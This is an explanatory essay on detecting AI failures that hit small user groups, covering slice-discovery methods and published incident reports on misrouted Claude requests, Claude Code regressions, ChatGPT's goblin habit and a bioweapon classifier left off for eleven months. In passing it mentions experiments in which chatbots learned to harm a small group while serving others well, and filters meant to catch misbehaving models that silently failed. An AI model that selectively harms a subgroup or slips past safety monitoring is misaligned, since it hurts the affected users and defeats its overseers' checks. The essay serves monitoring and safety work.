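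An operator could use the same design as a test before release. The operator would ask each question with and without a user profile, so a holiday or a change in traffic could not distort the comparison. About 400 questions would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as that of Claude 3 Opus, which refused 10.9% of questions with a profile and 3.6% without one. Testing 1,000 profiles would take roughly 400,000 requests, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each round of testing would wrongly flag about one profile.

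The test would cover only the traits somebody thought to put in a profile. Few people would think to include favourite colour, which is why automatic searches for failing groups are useful. Even with the right profile, questions about school science would not have exposed the therapy chatbot's behaviour. The operator would also have had to ask for the kind of advice the training had corrupted.

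## Methods for finding a failing group that nobody has defined

Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups that a model does badly on and that nobody has named in advance. It starts with examples labelled right or wrong and looks for traits that the wrong ones share. Researchers developed most of the methods on images and tables, and related tools now exist for conversations. In 2025, Dolin and colleagues still listed identifying the worst-affected subgroups as an open problem in medical AI.

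### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a single label can cover several different conditions, which can lead to hidden stratification. The label "lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours.

One example is a model that looks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Researchers measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. Measured separately, the AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for images without one.

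The model had probably learned to look for the chest drain, which appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set. Patients with a drain are already being treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on someone noticing the collapsed lung.

Experts can also list the subgroups in advance and label each one. Doing this for a hip fracture detection model showed that it caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The test set had just 38 subtle fractures, so the gap amounts to about three extra misses. Listing subgroups and reading through a model's mistakes both take a lot of expert time. A list covers only the subgroups its writers thought of, and someone reading through mistakes can easily overlook a rare pattern.

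### Searching combinations of recorded traits

If the operator records users' traits, a program can check the combinations:

1. Turn each trait into one or more yes-or-no properties.
2. Measure the failure rate for each property, then for each pair, then for each set of three.
3. Discard any group below a minimum size, along with every narrower group inside it, since those can only be smaller.
4. Rank the remaining groups by size and failure rate, and show the top few to a person.

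Twenty yes-or-no traits give 9,920 groups defined by up to three traits. A computer can check them quickly, but the number of labels limits which groups can be tested. If each group needs 410 labels, as in the single test, a search of one day's 10,000 random labels must exclude every group with less than 4.1% of traffic. Collecting enough labels for the broken segment, which has 0.5% of traffic, would take just over eight days.

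The search is also limited to traits in the records, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the traits available to developers. One remedy is to have a model describe each example with tags and then search the tags. *HiBug2* (2025) builds groups this way from combinations of tags, such as an object's colour and pose. Fixing one failing group also improved results in other groups that shared some of its tags, so several failing groups may have the same underlying fault.

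Yes-or-no tags are a poor fit for traits that vary by degree, such as the strength of a user's dialect. *GH-ESD* (2025), another method for images, scores how strongly each example fits a hypothesis and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises.

### Clustering a model's representations

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. A program can sort these lists into clusters without using any recorded traits, measure the error rate in each cluster, and show the worst clusters to a person, who tries to work out what the examples in each have in common.

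Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points around a chosen number of centres. They considered only clusters with more than 100 images. For pneumothorax, chest drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one, so a person comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on a set of bone X-rays. Images with metal implants, which the model classified well, made up 26% of the low-error cluster and 29% of the high-error one.

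*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that a network learns in training to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so the trait behind the errors may be missing from its representation. Clustering the representation could then miss the failing group. Clustering a chatbot's requests by their text would have the same problem if the fault were in a server, because the text of a request does not depend on whether the server that receives it is broken.

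Researchers compare these methods by building a known weakness into a model and checking whether each method finds it. A common score is precision at 10. *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines it by taking the ten examples that a method ranks as most likely to belong to each group it has found, and measuring what share of them belong to the planted group. The score comes from the discovered group that matches best. Domino, a clustering method that Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, correctly identified 36% of 1,235 such groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

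This score overstates how useful the methods are to an operator, because the tester knows the answer and can pick the best match among all the discovered groups, while an operator would have to investigate each one. *HiBug2* adds that there is no standard way to evaluate slice discovery, and that failing groups in real data have no official answer to check against.

Small groups are much harder to find. In *CB-SLICE*'s comparison, several methods, including Domino and k-means, sorted the data into two to 20 groups. Suppose the operator sorts one day's 10,000 labelled conversations into 20 equal clusters of 500, each normally with ten failures. A segment with 5% of traffic could fill a whole cluster and raise its failures to 30. The segment in the running example could fill only a tenth of a cluster and raise its failures to 12, an increase well within chance variation.

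Smaller clusters reduce this dilution, but their failure rates are noisier. With 200 clusters of 50, the broken segment could make up a whole cluster, which would have three failures instead of the one expected in a healthy cluster. However, about 16 healthy clusters would also have three or more failures by chance.

### SHIFT: testing for any badly affected group

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that compares labelled data from two settings, such as two hospitals or two periods. It first tests whether any group's error rate has risen unacceptably, and then tests which variables could explain the rise. The analyst sets the minimum group size and the largest tolerable rise in advance.

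The method splits the rise in a group's error rate into two parts:

rise in error = effect of changed outcomes + effect of changed mix

The first part covers cases where the model is now wrong more often for people with the same recorded traits as before. The second covers changes in who belongs to the group, for example if it now includes more people whom the model always served badly. The fault in the running example belongs to the first part, because the same questions now get worse answers.

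For changed outcomes, the procedure is:

1. Split the labelled data into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit models that predict each person's chance of an error in the old setting and in the new one. The suspect group is everyone whose predicted error has risen by more than the tolerance.
3. On the test part, check whether the suspect group's error really did rise by more than the tolerance.
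4. If it did, take each small set of variables and test whether a change involving those variables alone could account for the rise. Any set that the test can't rule out is a possible explanation.

The test part played no role in choosing the suspect group, so the search does not bias the result. The fourth step is weaker when data are scarce, because the test can then rule out almost none of the possible explanations.

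Singh and colleagues simulated changes that affected only one subgroup, using 8,000 records from each setting and a minimum group size of 5%. SHIFT detected a change in outcomes in 56% of the simulated datasets and a change in mix in 94%. The better of two general tests for differences between datasets detected these changes in 26% and 46%, respectively. Detecting that some group was affected was easier than identifying its members. SHIFT recovered the true group with 73.7% accuracy for changed outcomes and 41.9% for changed mix.

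SHIFT was also tested on two real problems. One involved a model trained on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% in Louisiana. SHIFT found a group, making up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4%, and pointed to demographic variables as an explanation. Retraining the model for everyone raised its overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, while a repair limited to the affected group and the demographic variables raised it to 0.748. The uncertainty ranges of the two repairs overlap.

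The general retraining also created a new failing group, whose AUC was 0.418, worse than guessing. With the targeted repair, that group's AUC was 0.664. Both figures are very uncertain, but an operator who responds to a failure by retraining for everyone should check whether other groups now fail.

In the other case, a model for predicting unplanned returns to hospital moved from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1%. It fell by 15.4% for one group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. SHIFT's leading explanation was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. Once they corrected this difference, the drop in accuracy linked to the changed mix was no longer significant.

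The result is impressive because the method led to a specific fault that someone could fix. But each of the two groups made up about half of the data, so they were far larger than a small, unmonitored segment. In the running example, getting 410 test labels from the segment would require 82,000 test labels in total and, with an even split, another 82,000 for training. Collecting them would take more than 16 days, and SHIFT would still have to pick out the right group.

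### Why long searches find groups that aren't failing

Searching thousands of groups raises false alarms for the same reason that testing a thousand segments every day does. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a search of 9,920 healthy groups would flag about ten. These false alarms would look convincing because each group would have a high measured failure rate and a clear description.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a search for failing groups in a language model's answers to 115 questions from a public benchmark. The model got about half of them wrong. SliceLine, a program that searches combinations of traits, found a group with a 93% error rate. The researchers then tested properties of the questions one at a time, and in one analysis 20 of 34 seemed to change the error rate by at least ten percentage points. The strongest candidate was the number of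 names and similar phrases in a question. It showed a difference of 36 points in the half of the data used for the search, but five points in the other half.

The JANUS method compares each real property of the questions with decoys, which are copies of the properties shuffled at random among the questions. To be confirmed, a property must beat a threshold set by the decoys and then show a difference of at least ten points in held-out data. On a test with a deliberate weakness, the model failed 65% of questions that needed three table lookups and 7.5% of the rest, and JANUS found the pattern. JANUS confirmed no properties on either of two public benchmarks.

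The standard false discovery rate correction, combined with the same held-out check, gave the same results. In simulations with no real patterns, that combination falsely reported a pattern in about 1.5% of searches, compared with about 5% to 7% without the held-out check. JANUS falsely reported one in 2.6% to 8.5% of searches, so the decoys offered no advantage.

These safeguards also reject real patterns. With 115 to 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a genuine difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, even though the affected group was half of the data. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. Finding nothing in a search this small is therefore weak evidence that no group is failing.

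A live service, unlike a fixed benchmark, can use new traffic as held-out data. In the running example, correcting for 9,920 groups raises the number of labels needed from the segment to about 870, which take 17 days of random sampling to collect. The operator could instead run the uncorrected search after eight days, which should produce about ten false suspects and, most of the time, the real failing group. It could then label about 520 new conversations from each suspect group. This takes fewer than 6,000 labels, a little over half the daily labeling budget, as long as the suspect groups have enough traffic.

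### Clustering conversations without reading them

Chat services often lack both recorded traits and labels, and privacy limits who may read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations in bulk. One model summarises each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. The tool then turns the summaries into lists of numbers, clusters them with k-means, and discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any that still reveal private information. Analysts normally see only the descriptions and counts.

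In a test on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% to the correct one of 20 topics, and at least 92% in every language. But each topic made up about 5% of the data, so the test doesn't show how well Clio would find a group a tenth of that size. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviour.

Anthropic used Clio to find groups of users that its safety filters were wrongly flagging, though nobody had defined those groups in advance. The team had a model score how concerning each conversation was, compared those scores with the filters' flags for each cluster of conversations, and examined the clusters where the two disagreed. The filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with job applications, programmers with security-related questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about monsters' combat statistics.

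This is a useful success, but it comes from the tool's developer, and the paper doesn't report how many other groups Clio missed. More generally, Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mainly from vendors and other non-academic sources.

Clusters based on topics reveal a failing group only if its members ask about similar things. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research teams use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. In the running example, a sample of that size would contain about 1,250 conversations from the broken segment. If those conversations were all about one country's tax forms, they would fall into a few clusters with noticeably high failure rates. But if they came from screen reader users, who ask about all kinds of things, they would be spread across thousands of clusters and barely change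 the failure rate of any of them.

An operator could instead take only the bad conversations and cluster them by what went wrong. This might have suited the Claude Code bug described earlier, because the forgetfulness it caused is easy to describe even when the affected users have nothing visible in common.

### What minimum cluster sizes hide

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Of the 1,250 conversations from the broken segment, about 75 would be bad, which is enough to pass that minimum if they all landed in one cluster. A segment half the size would produce about 38 bad conversations, and the tool would discard the cluster or merge it with others. Merging can be just as harmful as discarding, because the merged cluster's description may cover several unrelated problems.

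Some minimums are higher. Anthropic's statistics on where people use Claude require at least 200 conversations per country, according to data notes reposted on Baselight. With that minimum and a sample of 250,000, a segment would need about 1.3% of traffic before its bad conversations could form a visible cluster. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes plans to raise the company's minimums for outside studies substantially. The operator could compensate with a larger sample, since the broken segment would produce 300 bad conversations in a full day's million. No one-day sample would reveal a clinic with 20 patients, because the tool also requires a minimum number of accounts.

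Minimum cluster sizes protect privacy, since a description of a very small cluster could identify someone. Annamalai and colleagues found that layered protections that include such minimums can still leak personal information, because they carry no formal guarantee. Anthropic turns the minimums off for its safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. An operator could search for badly served users the same way, but it would then hold detailed records about the people the minimums protect.

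Rare behaviour can still be counted by searching for it directly, but only if someone already knows to look for it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from one week and reported that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002%. If that percentage applies to the whole sample, there were about five such conversations, too few to form a cluster when the minimum cluster size is 50.

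### Model graders as a search tool

A model grader can also read a sample of conversations and answer a broad question about each, such as whether the assistant did anything unexpected. The operator can then group the answers and look for patterns without a list of failing groups or faults. In the Clio study, a model's scores for how concerning each conversation was had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's scores across 200 conversations.

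That result doesn't extend to the judgements needed to search for bad answers, which concern a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. According to Anthropic's appendix, the published accuracy figures came from questions about topics, and the original study did not validate these other judgements.

Graders also tend to report problems that don't exist. A grader asked to criticize every conversation will find something to criticize, however trivial. According to Anthropic, it may label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and describe a correct answer given without hedging as overconfident. Cluster descriptions can then exaggerate these criticisms further. Anthropic recommends giving the grader an explicit "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select suspicious conversations first.

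The wording of the question also affects the results. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's study because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. The outside teams had tested their questions on public chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the original conversations.

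Clustering is also hard to use for monitoring over time because two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster that appears this week may reflect the algorithm rather than a new fault. An operator could avoid this by fixing the groups after one run and sorting later conversations into them. Each discovered group would then be an ordinary segment with its own failure rate. Someone should first read a sample from the group, with users' permission if necessary, to check that the answers are bad.

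## What AI companies' incident reports show

Real failures are a harder test of monitoring than planted ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of four failures that affected one part of their traffic most, with enough dates to estimate how long each lasted. Users complained about three of them before the company knew the cause. The fourth lasted eleven months, and the people it affected had no reason to complain.

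### Claude in 2025: requests on the wrong servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on August 5, 2025, 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for very long inputs, where they got worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how the system balances work between servers, and many more requests went to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

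The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. If the 0.8% had been spread evenly, every user would have received one response in 125 from a wrong server, whereas with perfectly sticky routing, one user in 125 would have received all their responses from one.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That is far above the 0.8% of messages that were misrouted, mainly because a programmer may send hundreds of messages in a few weeks and is counted after a single misrouted one. Publishing only the smaller number would have made the fault look negligible. The share of misrouted messages also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so Vertex AI customers had little reason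 to believe the complaints.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. By then two more bugs were active. According to The Decoder, one put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the other made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

Engineers found the last of these hard to reproduce. It depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An engineer who replayed a user's complaint could get a good answer and conclude that nothing was wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that developers also pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds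 of hardware. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the complaints didn't point to one recognisable fault.

Anthropic already had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups, but it wrote that its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that checks only the finished program misses errors that the model made and repaired along the way, even though the user had to wait for those repairs.

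Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers they were trying to explain.

Even with labels from live traffic, the problem would have been hard to detect from the overall failure rate in the first weeks. If requests sent to the wrong servers failed 6% of the time instead of 2%, as in the running example, the overall rate rose by about 0.03 percentage points in early August and by 0.64 points in the worst hour. Splitting the labels by server type would have made the early rise much easier to see.

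Anthropic began correcting the routing on September 4. According to the developer news site faun.dev, it finished on September 16 on Vertex AI and September 18 on Bedrock. On September 12, Anthropic had already posted in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues. The post may have referred only to Anthropic's own products. The errors left on Vertex AI were also too rare, at fewer than four requests in a million, for almost any quality measure to detect.

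Anthropic said it would run more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on live systems, and build better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. But when only 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, as they were at first, a continuous test that sent its requests at random would have reached one of those servers only once in 125 tries on average.

### Claude Code in 2026: three overlapping changes

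The bug in sessions left idle for over an hour came from the second of three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. In the first, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. In the third, on April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words.

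Each change affected a different part of traffic. The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems. Claude Code users described very different symptoms depending on when they used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's account doesn't include the share of traffic each change affected, so outsiders can't tell how much the unaffected traffic hid the problems.

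Because the problems overlapped, engineers also had almost no normal period to compare against. Anthropic undid the first change on April 7, fixed the idle-session bug on April 10 and removed the word limits on April 20. Between March 4 and April 20, at most five days, April 11 to 15, were free of all three problems.

Only the idle-session bug is a typical example of a hidden fault in a small segment. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and staff's own use of the program. The display change masked it in most command-line sessions. Staff were also using a slightly different product from the public's, with an experimental change to how the servers queue messages, which made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause once they were looking for it.

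Cache misses might have revealed the bug. Claude Code stores recently processed text in a cache to avoid processing it again. A resumed session should miss the cache once and then use it normally. The bug kept deleting old reasoning, so the session also missed the cache on later turns, which Anthropic thinks explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A program can count cache misses without judging the quality of the answers, which was hard to do. If Anthropic had plotted the misses by turn for sessions that had sat idle for an hour, the bug would probably have stood out.

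The lower effort setting was a different sort of problem because Anthropic had changed it on purpose and told users. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits. When users objected, the company first redesigned the controls so the setting was easier to change, but most people kept the default. The company reversed the decision after 34 days, having spent most of that time working out what users wanted. Monitoring by segment would have added little to what it already knew.

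The word limits passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers found the damage only after running a broader set of evaluations and removing lines of the instructions one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The same drop in two models is less likely to be chance than a single bad result among many evaluations.

Drops of that size are easy to miss. If a model solves half the tasks in a test, an engineer needs about 5,800 tasks per version for a 90% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but probably not to the few dozen in a typical quick check.

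Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model separately and to have more staff use the exact public version. Wider staff use alone might not have caught the idle-session bug, because the display change hid it in public versions too. The company also had two of its models review the faulty code change. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one known bug and did not measure how many false alarms a model reviewer would raise on correct code.

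### ChatGPT's goblins

The clearest published example of finding a cause by breaking data down by segment concerns ChatGPT's mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Nobody at the company found this especially alarming, and the habit continued.

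A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI traced the mentions to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that prompted ChatGPT to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

This segment was unusually easy to examine. Users had picked the personality from a menu, so OpenAI had a record of who was in the segment, and a program can count a word without anyone judging the answer. A rise in one segment is also easier to see in the overall rate when the word is rare. If an odd word normally appears in 1 of 100,000 answers, but in 1 of 1,000 in a segment with 2.5% of traffic, the overall rate is about 3.5 in 100,000, more than three times the normal one. In the running example, tripling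 the failures within the segment raises the overall rate by only 1%, because ordinary failures are much more common.

The breakdown led investigators to examine training. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

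That explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the third that appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked the words through training both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. But mentions without the instructions started from a tiny base, so even a tenfold rise would look almost flat on a chart of absolute numbers, and readers could wrongly conclude that the habit had stayed within Nerdy conversations.

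OpenAI thinks the habit of mentioning goblins spread because later training reused the model's own answers. A reward for playfulness favoured some answers that mentioned goblins, and the next round of training taught the model to imitate those answers in general. Many of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins. Investigators also found unwarranted mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

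OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Staff spotted the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it.

In the experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, chatbots learned to harm a small group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, a reward that applied to a small group changed the answers other people got. An operator who finds a fault in one segment should therefore keep measuring it in others after the repair, because the fault may have started in that segment and spread.

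### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The company disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

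The filter failed completely for everything that passed through one kind of platform. A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use stopped the system from blocking suspicious conversations and from logging them for review.

With the log switched off, counting flagged conversations would not have revealed the failure, because a platform with no filter and a platform with only harmless conversations both produce zero flags. It would have been better to compare the number of exchanges the filter examined with the number that took place. These are about equal on a healthy platform, but here they would have been zero and 400,000 a day, a difference that is clear without labels or statistics. A scripted user sending a harmless test phrase that the filter should flag would also have exposed the failure on the first day, provided it used the same platform and setting.

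Both checks work only if someone has listed the platform as a place where the filter should run. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. The company later acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk in that report. An operator similarly misses a group of users when nobody has named the combination of traits that defines it.

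The platforms' users were also unlikely to report the fault. People complain when a filter blocks something harmless, which can't happen when the filter isn't running.

*AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the later review was possible because Anthropic still had the conversations. The company had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during the eleven months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

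That conclusion is reasonable, but the review has limits. Reading flagged transcripts reveals the model's false alarms but not the conversations it should have flagged. The red-teaming sample was also small. If ten of the 378 transcripts had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in red-teaming, because a malicious user and a legitimate tester may type the same things.

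Anthropic later changed its February assessment of this category of risk from "very low" to "low", which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls "a quiet retroactive downgrade". The same document describes another filter that had silently stopped working. It was supposed to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of training data, but a wrong setting had made it ineffective for several generations of models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the mistakes themselves, how long they often last and how much traffic they reach.

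### How long each failure lasted

| Failure | Share of traffic | Began | Repaired | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests on wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | August 5, 2025 | September 4–18, 2025 | 30–44 days | Users |
| Lower effort setting in Claude Code | Not published, but most users kept it | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days | Users |
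| Idle-session bug in Claude Code | Not published | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days | Users |
| Word limits in Claude Code | Not published | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days | Engineers already investigating complaints |
| ChatGPT's goblins | 2.5% of responses, with 66.7% of mentions | November 2025 or earlier | Partly, from mid-March 2026 | At least four months | Users and staff |
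| Missing filter on contractor platforms | Not published (about 400,000 exchanges a day) | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months | Apparently Anthropic |

How much these faults annoyed users fits their durations better than how many users they affected. The faults that stopped people from working were gone within about six weeks, the amusing one lasted for months, and the one that bothered nobody lasted longest. The lower effort setting reached most users of the affected models, yet it lasted more than twice as long as a bug confined to idle sessions. Six faults at two companies are far too few to establish a rule, though, and the repair dates don't all mean the same thing. For example, OpenAI's models still mentioned goblins after it removed the Nerdy personality.

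In several cases, most of the delay came before the company recognised that something was wrong. Complaints about the misrouted requests began in early August 2025, but Anthropic started investigating only about three weeks later and began the repair perhaps ten days after that. In a separate breach on the contractor platforms, a few contractors used a security flaw to access models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

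More sensitive alerts would have helped with only some of this delay. OpenAI had measured the goblins in November and decided they didn't matter. Anthropic knew that medium effort lowered quality a little. Both companies had measurements but lacked an agreed limit, such as an SLO provides, beyond which somebody had to act.

### User reports as an alarm

Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the Claude Code problems because users sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

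Conversations that users submit as feedback are very useful to engineers, even when there are few of them. Under the privacy rules that slowed the 2025 investigation, engineers can read a conversation more easily once the user has submitted it. Unlike a post complaining that Claude has become stupid, a submitted conversation identifies an answer the user thought was bad and contains the evidence an engineer needs.

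A few users did much of the investigation themselves. During the 2026 episode, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing about 234,000 tool calls. One customer's files can't show how common a fault is, but a before-and-after record of that size is much harder to dismiss as the user's frustration.

Users are better at noticing a change than at explaining it. In 2025, many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models to cope with demand. The company answered that it never does this and that bugs were the only cause. The users who found ChatGPT overfamiliar weren't complaining about goblins, but their complaints still led OpenAI to the right kind of check. An operator who dismisses a report because the user's theory is wrong may be ignoring a correct observation.

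Operators can explain the change more easily if every complaint automatically records how the service handled the request, including details such as the server type, the program's version and how long the session had been idle. They can then check whether any of these is more common among complaints than in ordinary traffic. In the 2025 case, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. If those requests drew complaints at three times the normal rate, they would have made up about 2.4% of all complaints. An operator would need about 1,100 complaints to distinguish 2.4% from 0.8% with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, fewer than 100 complaints would have been enough.

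This comparison needs far fewer observations than labelling random traffic, because people complain mainly about bad answers, so the complaints are already partly sorted. It also doesn't require anyone to read the conversations. Testing a hundred recorded properties takes more complaints than testing one, as with watching many segments. The comparison would find a faulty server type much sooner than a badly served dialect, which the logs may not record.

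The three cases in which users reported the problem probably make complaints look like a more reliable way to detect failures than they are for small groups. Many of Claude's most vocal users are programmers, who find out quickly when code doesn't run, know how to write a bug report and can compare experiences online with thousands of others. ChatGPT has an enormous number of users who might notice a strange word. Twenty patients of one clinic who got subtly worse answers about their medicines would have none of these advantages.

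### Which failures companies publish

Companies choose which failures to describe, and their reasons affect what outsiders can learn. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Willison, who welcomed the detail, noted that the company's reputation for reliability had suffered. A company gains most from a frank explanation when its customers already know that something went wrong. It is therefore unsurprising that users noticed most of these faults, and this is weak evidence of how often users are the first to notice faults in general.

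Companies rarely publish accounts of faults that their monitoring caught within an hour, because there is little to explain. The published cases therefore make monitoring look worse than it is. They can show how a fault got past a company's checks, but not what share of faults those checks stop.

The contractor gap is better evidence in one respect, because no public outcry forced Anthropic to disclose it. Anthropic reported it in a periodic document covering a fixed span of months, and a regular schedule makes it harder to write only about failures people have already heard of. Mowshowitz considered the disclosures mildly good news if they are representative, and bad news if Anthropic withheld the worst incidents or if many similar ones exist.

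Outsiders have had little chance to check which is true. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the document for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's text, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but reviewers working on those terms can test the company's reasoning much better than they can find an incident it left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

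Anthropic also had one of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code. According to the resulting review, which Anthropic published, the company had removed one incident entirely, even though it was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and could have been included without the sensitive details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in how the company is run, can demand an outside audit of these documents but, according to The Next Web, has not done so.

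Three of the four incidents come from Anthropic, but that doesn't mean its services fail more often than its competitors' do. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The number of failures a company publishes depends at least as much on its openness as on its reliability, so customers who chose the supplier with the fewest published failures would be rewarding companies for not disclosing them.

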